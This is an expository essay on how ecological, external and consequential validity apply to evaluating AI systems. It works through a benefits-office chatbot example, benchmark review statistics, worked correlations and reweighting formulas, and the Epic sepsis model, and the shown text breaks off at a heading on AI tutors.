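# Ecological, External and Consequential Validity in the Evaluation of AI Systems

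## What a test score for an AI system is meant to support

Psychologists and education researchers developed the terms ecological, external and consequential validity to judge whether a test result justifies what people conclude from it. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too. Ecological validity concerns how closely the conditions of a test resemble the conditions of use. External validity concerns whether a result holds elsewhere. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a score.

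Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, that is, a fixed set of items and a rule for turning a system's answers into a number. GSM8K, a popular example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and its score is the share of problems for which the system's final answer matches the correct one.

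Few people care about the particular problems on a test for their own sake. They use the score as evidence of something more general. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider GSM8K a generally sound measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they want a clearer case from anyone who uses the same score to support a broader claim about logical reasoning.

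*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every measurement task has the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". This template makes it easier to spot when a score is being stretched to support a broader claim. One of the paper's examples is a search assistant that sometimes produces stereotypes. If evaluators want to know how often this happens in ordinary use, but sample from sessions in which testers deliberately provoked the system, they will vastly overestimate the rate even if they count correctly, because they have sampled the wrong population.

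Suppose a benefits office is considering a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and the vendor reports that it answered 82% of test questions correctly. In the template, the amount is a percentage, the concept is correctness, the instances are the chatbot's answers, and the population is whatever set of questions the vendor drew from. The office cares about a different population, the questions its own claimants will type. Claimants will use their own words and often leave out the fact that decides their case.

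### Validity belongs to the claim

Validity is how far evidence and reasoning support a stated conclusion or action drawn from a test score. Calling a test itself valid is therefore imprecise. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) write that "validity is a property of inferences." They give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop. The taps were accurate, but the inference that the horse could do arithmetic was wrong.

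Educational testers in the United States work from the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association and two partner organizations. It treats validity as a property of particular interpretations and uses of scores. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, turns this principle into a procedure. An evaluator writes out, as an argument, every inference and assumption that leads from the test responses to the proposed interpretation or use, then judges whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible.

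For the benefits office the argument might run as follows:

1. The marking was sound, so the chatbot did answer 82% of the questions correctly.
2. The questions were a fair sample of questions about benefits, so it would do about as well on others of the same kind.
3. Claimants will put their questions much as the test did, so it will do about as well with them.
4. Claimants who receive a correct answer will understand it and act on it, so fewer of them will miss money they are owed.
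5. The office should buy the chatbot.

The vendor's figure rests on step 1 and gives some support to step 2, depending on how the vendor chose the questions, but it provides no evidence for the other steps. Another thousand similar questions would not change this, because strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence for a later one. An office that only wanted to rule out the worst of five products would need much less of this argument. Salaudeen and colleagues, cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), state the general rule that broader claims need stronger evidence.

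Many claims are about attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reasoning or medical competence. Measurement researchers call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the idea with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs several kinds of evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims,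 which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the measurements the instrument yields. They observe that machine-learning practitioners tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. This can produce odd results. When Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. The rankings are fair evidence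 against reading BBQ accuracy as a plain measure of bias. They are weaker evidence about bias benchmarks in general because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, low agreement among them may only mean that "bias" covers several different things.

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the thing it varied, and nothing else, caused the difference observed. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called it the "basic minimum" for interpreting any experiment and listed the rival causes that an experimenter has to exclude. If the benefits office tried the chatbot for three months and complaints fell by a fifth, the chatbot might not be the cause. The office might also have simplified its claim form in the second month, a threat that Campbell and Stanley call "history". The claimants who struggled most might have given up and dropped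 out of the figures. Or the trial might have begun after an exceptionally bad quarter, and complaints would have drifted back towards normal anyway. Assigning claimants at random to the chatbot or the telephone line removes much of this doubt, though Shadish and colleagues warn that uneven dropout can spoil even a randomised experiment. The vendor's 82% does not raise this problem, because the vendor made no comparison, but a claim that the chatbot changes something does.

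### Three questions for the benefits office

Even if the office is satisfied that the marking was sound and that the test measures knowledge of benefit rules, it does not yet know whether to buy the AI system.

The office might first ask whether the test conditions are like its own. This is a question of ecological validity, which is how far the tasks, users and surroundings of a test represent those of the setting a claim is about. The office can partly answer it by comparing the vendor's questions with a month of its own enquiries. If the vendor's questions are tidy single sentences, while claimants' enquiries involve half-remembered letters, arrears and a partner who has just moved out, the office can see the mismatch without running another test.

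External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, versions of the system, outcomes and times. This is a separate question from whether the test resembles real use. A vendor could build the test from real enquiries in a real office, and the 82% could still fail to carry over because the vendor has since replaced the underlying model or because the benefit rules changed in April. An artificial test may also predict performance in the office well, but only evidence from that office or similar places can show whether it does.

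Consequential validity concerns how the effects of interpreting and using a score bear on whether that use is justified. Samuel Messick's unified theory of validity made such effects part of validation. If the office makes 80% a condition of purchase, vendors have a reason to tune their products to the test, and next year's 82% may mean less than this year's. If managers read 82% as "nearly always right" and close the telephone line, claimants who get a wrong answer lose the person who would have caught the mistake. Both are effects of using the score, whereas wrong advice from the chatbot, and the payment a claimant misses because of it, are effects of using the system. The two are easy to confuse because a bad decision about the score is often the reason the system is put in front of claimants.

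### Where a test takes place and what it can catch

The vendor ran its test on a computer, with no claimants present. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper arguing for a new approach to AI evaluation, calls this testing *in silico*, which uses computational methods alone. Testing *in vitro* means a traditional laboratory experiment. For example, the benefits office might invite forty people to a room and give them set problems to solve with the chatbot. Work *in situ* observes the activity in its natural place or context, which for the office means real claimants using the chatbot at home or at the counter, with their own money at stake.

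Schwartz and colleagues also sort what an evaluation can find into three orders of effect. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a correct or incorrect answer about housing costs. Second-order effects are longer-term impacts that may follow deployment, such as claimants no longer telephoning, appeals rising, or staff forgetting rules they no longer explain. Third-order effects are broader changes that may result from AI's role in society, such as a shift in what citizens expect of any public office. The boundary between the last two is unclear. The paper's abstract counts cultural and economic change as second-order, and only a footnote distinguishes third-order effects.

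The same paper matches four kinds of evaluation to the effects each can reach.

| Kind of evaluation | Orders of effect | Where it takes place | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First | In silico | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First and second | In silico, in vitro, in situ | Do users get any value from its summaries? |
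| Verification and validation | First and second | In silico, in vitro, in situ | Does it perform as the vendor claims? |
| Programme evaluation | Second and third | In vitro, in situ | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

Where an evaluation takes place is separate from which order of effects it studies, although benchmarking combines in silico testing with first-order effects. An official who marks the chatbot's answers in logs of real conversations is studying first-order effects in situ. Second-order effects are harder to study in silico, because something on the computer has to stand in for the claimants, and the value of the result depends on how well it represents them.

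### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

An office that wanted help with its argument might turn to the researchers who build benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues reviewed what those researchers provide. They began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189. They then used the language model GPT-4o mini to screen out articles that did not fit the review's criteria, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and coded each on its definitions, tasks, metrics and claims.

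Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The rest published a benchmark and scores without arguing that the benchmark measures what the scores are supposed to show. Even where evidence was presented, it could be as little as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

Only 16.0% of those reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a small lead from noise. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% relied entirely on constructed ones. Another common practice was to use conveniently available data, which supplied all the items for 12.3% and some of the items for a further 27.0%. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of these definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is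 disputed. Claims mostly stayed within the chosen definitions. The reviewers recorded 435 cases where the two were consistent and 18 where they were not. The usual weakness was too little support for the claims, which were rarely exaggerated.

The appendix gives the figure that matters most to the benefits office, which is how many articles compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. An article might, for example, compare a model's score on medical exam questions with its performance in supporting doctors. Reviewers found such a comparison in 23 articles and none in 308. In 119 cases, they judged the benchmark realistic in itself. The main text reports that 31.2% made the comparison, but this seems to count the 119 along with the 23, which would make the practice look about six times as common as it was.

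These numbers are approximate. Only 46 articles had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and everything after 2024. Still, 23 out of 445 would be a small share even if the count doubled.

Critics of current testing claim that tests run entirely on a computer weaken ecological, external and consequential validity, and that observing people as they use a system in its own setting strengthens all three. These claims rest on little direct comparison of the two methods.

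## Ecological validity: whether the test represents the conditions of use

Psychologists have used the term "ecological validity" in several ways since the 1940s, so whether computer-only tests weaken it depends on which meaning is intended. Egon Brunswik introduced the term and also proposed a separate rule for designing experiments. Later writers treated the two as the same.

### Brunswik's correlation and his sampling rule

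A driver at dusk has no direct access to her distance from a pedestrian, but the size of the pedestrian's image on her retina is a fairly good guide because most adults are of similar height. Brunswik, who studied perception, called a signal of this kind a proximal cue and the thing it indicates a distal variable. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that he used "ecological validity" for the correlation between the two. The term measured a property of an environment, not the realism of an experiment. Image size has high ecological validity as a cue to distance on a street full of adults, but less outside a primary school when school lets out, because a small image may belong to a child who is close.

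Brunswik argued for representative design, in which an experimenter first specifies the conditions a conclusion concerns and then draws the test conditions from them. Psychologists already accepted that conclusions about schoolchildren require a sample of schoolchildren, and Brunswik applied the same logic to stimuli, tasks and situations. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the rule strictly, saying that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

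Laboratory experimenters in Brunswik's day, by contrast, isolated one or two factors, varied them independently and held the rest steady. This makes causes easier to identify but produces combinations that seldom occur outside the laboratory. Someone who built a test for the benefits office this way, crossing age with housing, would write as many questions about nineteen-year-old homeowners as about seventy-year-old ones. A random sample of last month's enquiries would instead reflect how often the office deals with each group.

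### Bronfenbrenner's definition and the everyday one

In 1977 the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner gave the term a different meaning. For him a study had ecological validity to the extent that its subjects experienced an environment with the properties the investigator assumed it had. Nothing in this definition requires a natural setting. A laboratory suits a study of how young children behave in a strange place. It suits a study of their behaviour at home badly, because a strange room tends to make them anxious and less socially competent, and an investigator who overlooks this will misread what they do. (A model that recognises a test as a test raises a similar problem.)

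The everyday meaning of "ecological validity" is looser. Ulric Neisser, a cognitive psychologist, warned in 1976 that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, so that its results have little relevance to what people wanted to explain. A later textbook made it a principle that research must resemble the real world so that its results will generalise to it. Holleman and colleagues found authors applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and even data.

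Hammond, whose history of the term Holleman and colleagues follow, says the muddle arose because writers confused the correlation Brunswik called ecological validity with his representative design. They used the name "ecological validity" for the purpose of representative design, which was to make results generalise, but mostly left out the sampling. Representative design requires a researcher to name the target conditions, whereas people can call a test "like the real world" without saying which part of the world they mean.

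AI researchers inherited the definition that merges ecological with external validity. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats ecological validity as a special case of external validity, concerned with how far findings generalise to naturally occurring situations. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests, defines it as whether performance on a measure generalises outside the laboratory. The paper lists it alongside predictive validity, defined as whether a measure agrees with outcomes that ought to go with it. Under these two definitions, it would be hard for a measure to have one kind of validity and lack the other.

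### What a correlation tells a buyer

Brunswik's own sense of ecological validity applies quite well to AI. The test score is the cue, and success in the field is what it indicates. Suppose the benefits office knows four systems' test scores and the percentage of tasks each completed in trial offices. The numbers here are invented.

| System | Test score | Field completion | Test score minus mean (75) | Field completion minus mean (47) | Product |
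|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | −15 | −7 | 105 |
| B | 70 | 50 | −5 | 3 | −15 |
| C | 80 | 48 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 90 | 50 | 15 | 3 | 45 |

The products add up to 140. The squared differences add up to 500 for the test and 68 for the field. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 500 × 68:

140 ÷ √34,000 = 140 ÷ 184.4 ≈ 0.76

A vendor could fairly call that a strong correlation. If we leave out system A, which the office would never buy, the means become 80 and 49.3. The test differences are then −10, 0 and 10, the field differences are about 0.67, −1.33 and 0.67, and their products are −6.7, 0 and 6.7. The products sum to zero, so the correlation among the best three systems is zero.

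Here, the test can only identify a bad system. An office that paid extra for D over B would get a system that scores 20 points higher on the test but completes no more tasks. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it affects most buyers, because they choose among leading products while published correlations often include many weak ones. Three or four systems are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same pattern could go unnoticed in a study of fifty systems if forty of them were poor. A buyer should therefore ask for the correlation among the systems on the shortlist.

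A correlation also does not measure the level of performance. If every system completed exactly half as many tasks in the field as its test score suggested, the correlation would be 1, but an office that expected a system to complete 90% of its tasks would find that it completed 45%.

### Looking like the setting and predicting it

Neuropsychologists have faced this problem because a clinic's memory test may be too abstract to show whether someone with a brain injury can cook a meal or buy food at a supermarket. One remedy is to make the test resemble those activities, a resemblance they call verisimilitude. Another is to check how well test scores predict patients' own reports and observed behaviour. They call this predictive relationship veridicality, and a test may have it without verisimilitude, or the reverse.

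The benefits office could meet both cases. One vendor might replay real enquiries and mark each reply against what an official had written. This test closely resembles the office's work, but it would predict performance there poorly if most failures in practice came from claimants who never sent the missing document. Another vendor might give its systems a page of rules for an imaginary tax and forty short cases to decide. This test doesn't resemble the office's work, but the office would be right to use it if the systems that scored best also resolved the most enquiries in trial offices.

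People usually want a score to predict performance. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of language-model benchmarks, argues that a high score is meaningless unless there is reason to think it estimates performance on related real tasks, and that such reasons are rare. *ChatBench* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on its own failed to predict its accuracy when people used it.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial and realistic tests of how strongly a model links occupations with gender. They adapted the artificial tests, which they call trick tests, from the existing literature. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to say whom the pronoun refers to. Another measures how likely the next word is to be male or female after an opening such as "accountant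 is". In the realistic tests, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short profile of an imaginary product user, and a paragraph for someone learning English.

They scored bias in three ways, and the choice of score makes a large difference. A model might make the main character a man in 29 of 30 stories about mechanics and a woman in 29 of 30 about nurses. For each job, the gap between the shares of men and women is 28/30, or 0.93, but in opposite directions. The neutrality score averages the sizes of the gaps and gives 0.93. The skew score averages them with their signs, so they cancel to 0 and the model appears balanced. The stereotype score counts a gap as positive when it follows the stereotype, so it also gives 0.93.

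Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three trick-test scores, but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons (three tasks, each scored three ways). A size chosen at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern.

The results of the realistic tests did not agree with one another either. How even-handed a model's bedtime stories were, for example, revealed little about bias in the user profiles it wrote, so even a realistic test can predict poorly outside the use it represents. Lum and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a separate bias test for each use.

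Their evidence is thin for so broad a conclusion. It comes from seven models, all now old, and the nine comparisons reuse the same generated texts. The researchers also wrote the realistic prompts themselves, without surveying how parents or teachers phrase such requests, and they did not measure effects on readers. The study also gives no example of the opposite case, an artificial test that predicts well. That case remains a sensible possibility for AI systems, and a reason to check an odd-looking test before discarding it.

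### Benchmark tasks and recorded use

Most AI research on ecological validity has examined how closely benchmark tasks resemble what people ask of AI systems. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues did this for systems that people operate in ordinary language, such as voice assistants. They described an ideal procedure that starts with people who need help with a task and ends by asking such people how satisfied they are with the trained system. They listed five ways benchmarks departed from it: computer-generated language, artificial tasks, participants who would never use the product, scripts that shaped what participants said, and interfaces that allowed only one question.

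VQA is a benchmark of more than 750,000 questions about photographs. One of its stated purposes was to help visually impaired people, but the questions came from sighted online workers who were asked to "stump this smart robot". Under Bronfenbrenner's definition, the results would lack ecological validity as evidence about helping blind people, because that reading assumes the workers were asking for help when they were playing a game. A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people. These questions were often conversational or incomplete, nearly always began with "what", and in 21% of cases required the system to read text. Many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Systems of the time struggled with the VizWiz questions.

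Scripts caused a subtler problem, because participants could copy their wording. In one hotel-booking dataset, participants read that the hotel "should be in the type of hotel", and one typed that the place "should be in a type of hotel". De Vries and colleagues thought artificial tasks were useful for trying out new ideas, but they objected to research that pursues small gains on such tasks, because nobody knows whether those gains carry over to a real product.

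*Is This It?* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2024) recorded what people say while doing a task. Nine participants wore mixed-reality headsets while an AI assistant talked them through tasks such as changing a computer's hard drive or binding a notebook. The word "it" appeared in 21% of the 284 utterances analysed, compared with 3% in OpenEQA, a benchmark whose questions came from people who watched videos of homes and imagined using an assistant. One participant held up a part and asked "Is this it?" To answer, a system must see the part and remember which one it has just named.

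Participants were talking to themselves in 42% of the utterances, so a good assistant would often have to stay silent. The speech recogniser returned "Ok" 33 times. Twelve of these meant that the participant had finished a step, eleven were self-talk and ten acknowledged something the assistant had said. A benchmark containing only questions can't test whether a system stays silent when it should. This was a pilot in a controlled laboratory space, so the percentages are rough and describe only the five tasks.

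Logs of chatbot conversations allow much larger comparisons. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked AI systems with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, the user's intention and the form of answer it called for.

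The three sources of user questions had very similar mixes of topics, with every pair scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. ClimaQA's mix was quite different, with a share of atmospheric science questions about 63 percentage points higher than the users' and almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. About 60% of its questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users also tended to need paragraphs or lists, while ClimaQA's questions required a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer. These differences in intention and form remained when the researchers compared only questions on atmospheric science, so the choice of topics does not explain them.

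Liu and colleagues describe the poor match with the public's questions as a failing of current climate benchmarks, but both benchmark datasets they compared are parts of ClimaQA, which tests graduate-level climate science. The mismatch is a defect only when someone cites the score as evidence that a chatbot can advise the public. Liu and colleagues also kept only the first message of each conversation, so their comparison leaves out users' later questions.

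Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used work tasks from a survey of Danish workers to identify six kinds of help. They then checked the six against data on more than four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had already matched to occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of all use, and each fitted at least one of the six kinds, often several. Of this use, 65.1% involved technical assistance, 58.9% involved reviewing someone's work, and 4.0% involved data structuring, such as reformatting a list of references.

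Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for either reviewing work or data structuring. The gap matters little for data structuring, which was only 4% of use, but reviewing was the second most common kind of help. The classification rests on their own judgement, and their list of benchmarks dates from 2025. Prompts sent to Claude may also be a poor sample of AI use in general. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI have non-technical jobs, and suggest that programmers are over-represented because they send many prompts in a row.

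*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in a browser or on a computer, with the whole labour market. It covers 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and work activities. In a check of 90 tasks, agreement between the model and two human annotators was about 90%.

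The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks almost never test interaction with other people, which most jobs involve. The researchers suspect that convenience explains this focus, since a computer can easily check whether a program runs. They acknowledge that software skills may help in many other jobs, which would reduce the mismatch somewhat.

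Their study also separates relevance from representativeness. A task about contracts counts as legal work even if it leaves out everything that makes contracts difficult. Of the tasks studied, 27% required only one skill. A benchmark can therefore include tasks from every occupation in the database without sampling any of them fairly, a distinction Brunswik would have recognised.

Some newer benchmarks explicitly relate their tasks to jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) assigns each of its 108 computer tasks to an occupational group and records the level of confidence in the match. Confidence is low for generic work such as formatting files, which could belong to almost any office job. *JobBench* (2026) objects to choosing tasks by economic value alone, which it says GDPval (work tasks that experts grade) and the Remote Labor Index (complete remote-work projects) mostly do. It builds on surveys asking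 workers which duties they would like to hand over to AI. A benchmark weighted by wages and one weighted by workers' wishes would contain different tasks, and each could represent its own target well.

These comparisons are good evidence that many benchmarks sample the wrong tasks for the broad claims people make from them. But none of them shows that a better-matched benchmark would rank systems differently, let alone that its ranking would be closer to the one found in actual use. Liu and colleagues compared questions without scoring any models on them, and Wang and colleagues did not observe any agents in a workplace. It is still unknown how much the mismatch distorts a choice between two systems.

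### Whether to keep the term

Holleman and colleagues think psychologists would be better off without most talk of ecological validity. They call the popular concept "ill-formed" and complain that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without saying what standard the experiments failed. An early example dates from 1899, when Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying a specific fault in them.

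Complexity is no easier to define. Vision scientists often show people a Gabor patch, a blurry striped disc that they can describe precisely with mathematics. Participants may have no idea what the disc is, though it seems simpler than a photograph of zebras, which they recognise at once. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the context they are interested in. Researchers should describe a study of two people baking a cake together, who seldom looked at each other, as evidence about "cake-baking attention". The benefits office could likewise ask how many housing-cost enquiries, typed by claimants on their phones, the chatbot answers correctly, rather than asking about "real-world performance".

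In 2025 Pinson, Janowski and Gross went further in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, urging engineers to drop the term. They examined 118 papers from the IEEE's library that had "ecological validity" in the title or abstract. In 44 the term never appeared in the body, and another 37 used it without defining it. The rest used it in different senses. Four used the perceptual sense that goes back to Brunswik, and one used Bronfenbrenner's.

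Pinson and colleagues argue that realism describes a method while validity describes results, so using one term for both encourages readers to assume that more realistic methods produce results that hold elsewhere. They would use "mundane realism" for how closely test conditions resemble everyday ones, and "external validity" for whether results generalise. This is close to the neuropsychologists' distinction, and the results of Lum and colleagues support keeping the two apart. However, "mundane realism" is a much less familiar term. The same library contained 16 publications that mention it and 1,625 that mention ecological validity.

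Schmuckler's encyclopedia article *Ecological Validity* (2026) defends the term. He argues that meanings change as people discuss an idea, and that departing from Brunswik's usage is not in itself a mistake. He shares the worry that careless use turns the term into a "checkbox" for one's own research or a "cudgel" against someone else's. He proposes, as he first did in 2001, judging a study's setting, stimuli and responses separately instead of giving the study a single verdict. Holleman and colleagues had already objected that, in practice, researchers using such schemes rate each dimension as more or less natural or complex, words that remain undefined, and that no formula exists for combining the ratings.

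That objection is much weaker once an evaluator names the target. The evaluator can then compare each dimension of the test with the same dimension of the target, without rating naturalness or calculating a total. If the target is members of the public asking a chatbot about climate change, ClimaQA's stimuli do not match because they cover the wrong topics, and its responses do not match because people want paragraphs and lists. The setting remains unexamined, since a log of first messages does not record where people were or what they did with the answer. Separate judgements are also more useful than a total for the benefits office, because some mismatches are much easier to fix than others. The office could replace unsuitable questions with a sample of its own enquiries in a week or two. Reproducing the setting, in which a claimant types on a phone in a queue and only half remembers a rent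 letter, would require actual claimants.

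## External validity: whether the result holds for other users, places and times

The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957. External validity concerned which populations, settings and variables an experiment's result generalised to. In 1963 Campbell and Stanley divided the variables into treatments and measurements, and Campbell and Thomas Cook later added times. Campbell and Stanley did not expect anyone to establish external validity completely, because doing so always requires an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

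Campbell had experiments in mind, but the same five things can vary between a test of an AI system and its use.

| What may vary | Counterpart in an AI test | How the benefits office's result could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | The people who use the system | Officials tried the chatbot, but claimants will use it |
| Settings | The place, the device and the help at hand | An adviser sat beside each user during the trial |
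| Treatments | The model, its instructions and the documents it searches | The vendor replaces the model after the test |
| Outcomes | What the evaluator measures | Answers are correct, but claims still arrive late |
| Times | The date of the test | The benefit rules change in April |

A treatment is harder to hold constant when it is an AI system. A drug keeps its formula after a trial, but a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the product's name. The office may then ask whether last year's result still holds without realizing that the result came from a different system.

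An unrepresentative test is misleading only if the result depends on the unrepresentative feature. If a chatbot helps old and young claimants equally, testing it on too many young people won't change the result. Campbell and Stanley therefore described threats to external validity as interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on something else. People who volunteer for a trial may respond differently from people who don't, and participants who know researchers are watching may try harder. A pretest may alert people to what the treatment will teach, so that the treatment works only on those who took the pretest.

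Messick used "external" in a different sense from Campbell. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) divides construct validity into six aspects. The "external aspect" concerns whether scores correlate with other measures, and with behaviour outside the test, in the way theory predicts. If the chatbot's score rises and falls with its score on a rival test of benefit rules, that is evidence about the external aspect. The "generalizability aspect" concerns whether scores hold across groups, settings and tasks, including whether the chatbot's score would hold in another office. This aspect is closer to what Campbell meant by external validity.

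### Carrying a result to a different population

A result that does not hold everywhere may still be useful to someone who knows how the new population differs from the old one. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can carry a result from one population to another, which they called transport, and what data they need to do it. The simplest case is a weighted average:

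P\*(y) = Σ_z P(y | z) P\*(z)

In this formula, y is the outcome, such as a completed enquiry, and z is a characteristic that affects it, such as the kind of user. P(y | z) is the success rate for each kind of user in the test. The asterisk marks the target population, so P\*(z) is each kind's share of the users there. The evaluator weights each success rate from the test by that kind's share of the target population, instead of its share of the test, and adds up the results. To transport a causal effect, the evaluator does the same with the effect measured for each kind of user.

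Suppose the vendor runs a new test, this time with people using the chatbot. Experienced staff make up 80% of the users and succeed 90% of the time. First-time claimants make up 20% and succeed 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. In the benefits office, only 30% of users would be experienced staff and 70% would be first-time claimants, so the same formula gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%. The office can make this correction before buying the chatbot, but only if the vendor publishes the results for each group, because a chatbot that succeeded 82% of the time with both groups would have the same overall rate and need no correction.

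The office then runs a pilot and finds that its first-time claimants succeed only 35% of the time. The true rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 35 = 51.5%, so the reweighted figure was more than ten points too high. The error came from the assumption that P(y | z) is the same in both places, that is, that a first-time claimant in the office is as likely to succeed as one in the test.

Such a failure often means that z was too coarse. Suppose that first-time claimants succeed 60% of the time with their decision letter in front of them and 10% of the time without it. If 80% of those in the test had the letter, their success rate would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50%. If only half of those in the office have it, the rate there would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35%. An evaluator who had recorded which claimants had the letter could have predicted the lower figure.

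Pearl and Bareinboim represent such knowledge in selection diagrams, which show the causes of an outcome and mark where two populations may differ. A researcher can use a diagram to work out whether any formula will transfer the result from one population to the other, and for some differences none will. Researchers need a different formula, for example, when the treatment changes z, as it would if using the chatbot prompted people to find their letters. But researchers draw the diagram from what they already know, and the mathematics can't be used to find a difference that everyone has overlooked. Reweighting also can't supply a success rate for a group that was absent from the test, such as claimants who need an interpreter.

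A small local sample is a good check. If 100 first-time claimants tried the chatbot and their true success rate was 35%, the observed rate would usually fall between about 26% and 44%. That is precise enough to rule out the 50% success rate the office had taken from the vendor.

### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

Hospitals faced this problem before chatbots were common. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model on records from three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

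In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had it. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so some of the drop in performance may reflect the different outcome measure. Even so, that would not make the alarm more useful to a hospital that relied on it to find patients who needed treatment.

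Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model locally, which the company expected hospitals to do before using it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In the formula's terms, a hospital that follows this advice estimates P(y | z) from its own data instead of using an estimate from elsewhere.

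### Three AI tutors in real classrooms

Studying a system in real use does not by itself show that the result will hold elsewhere, because the study may still cover only one setting. Robert Dipboye and Michael Flanagan argued in 1979 that findings from one workplace were no more likely to hold in a second workplace than findings from a laboratory. Realism can even make generalising harder. Messick pointed out that long, realistic tasks leave testers time for only a few, so the test gains depth but loses breadth.

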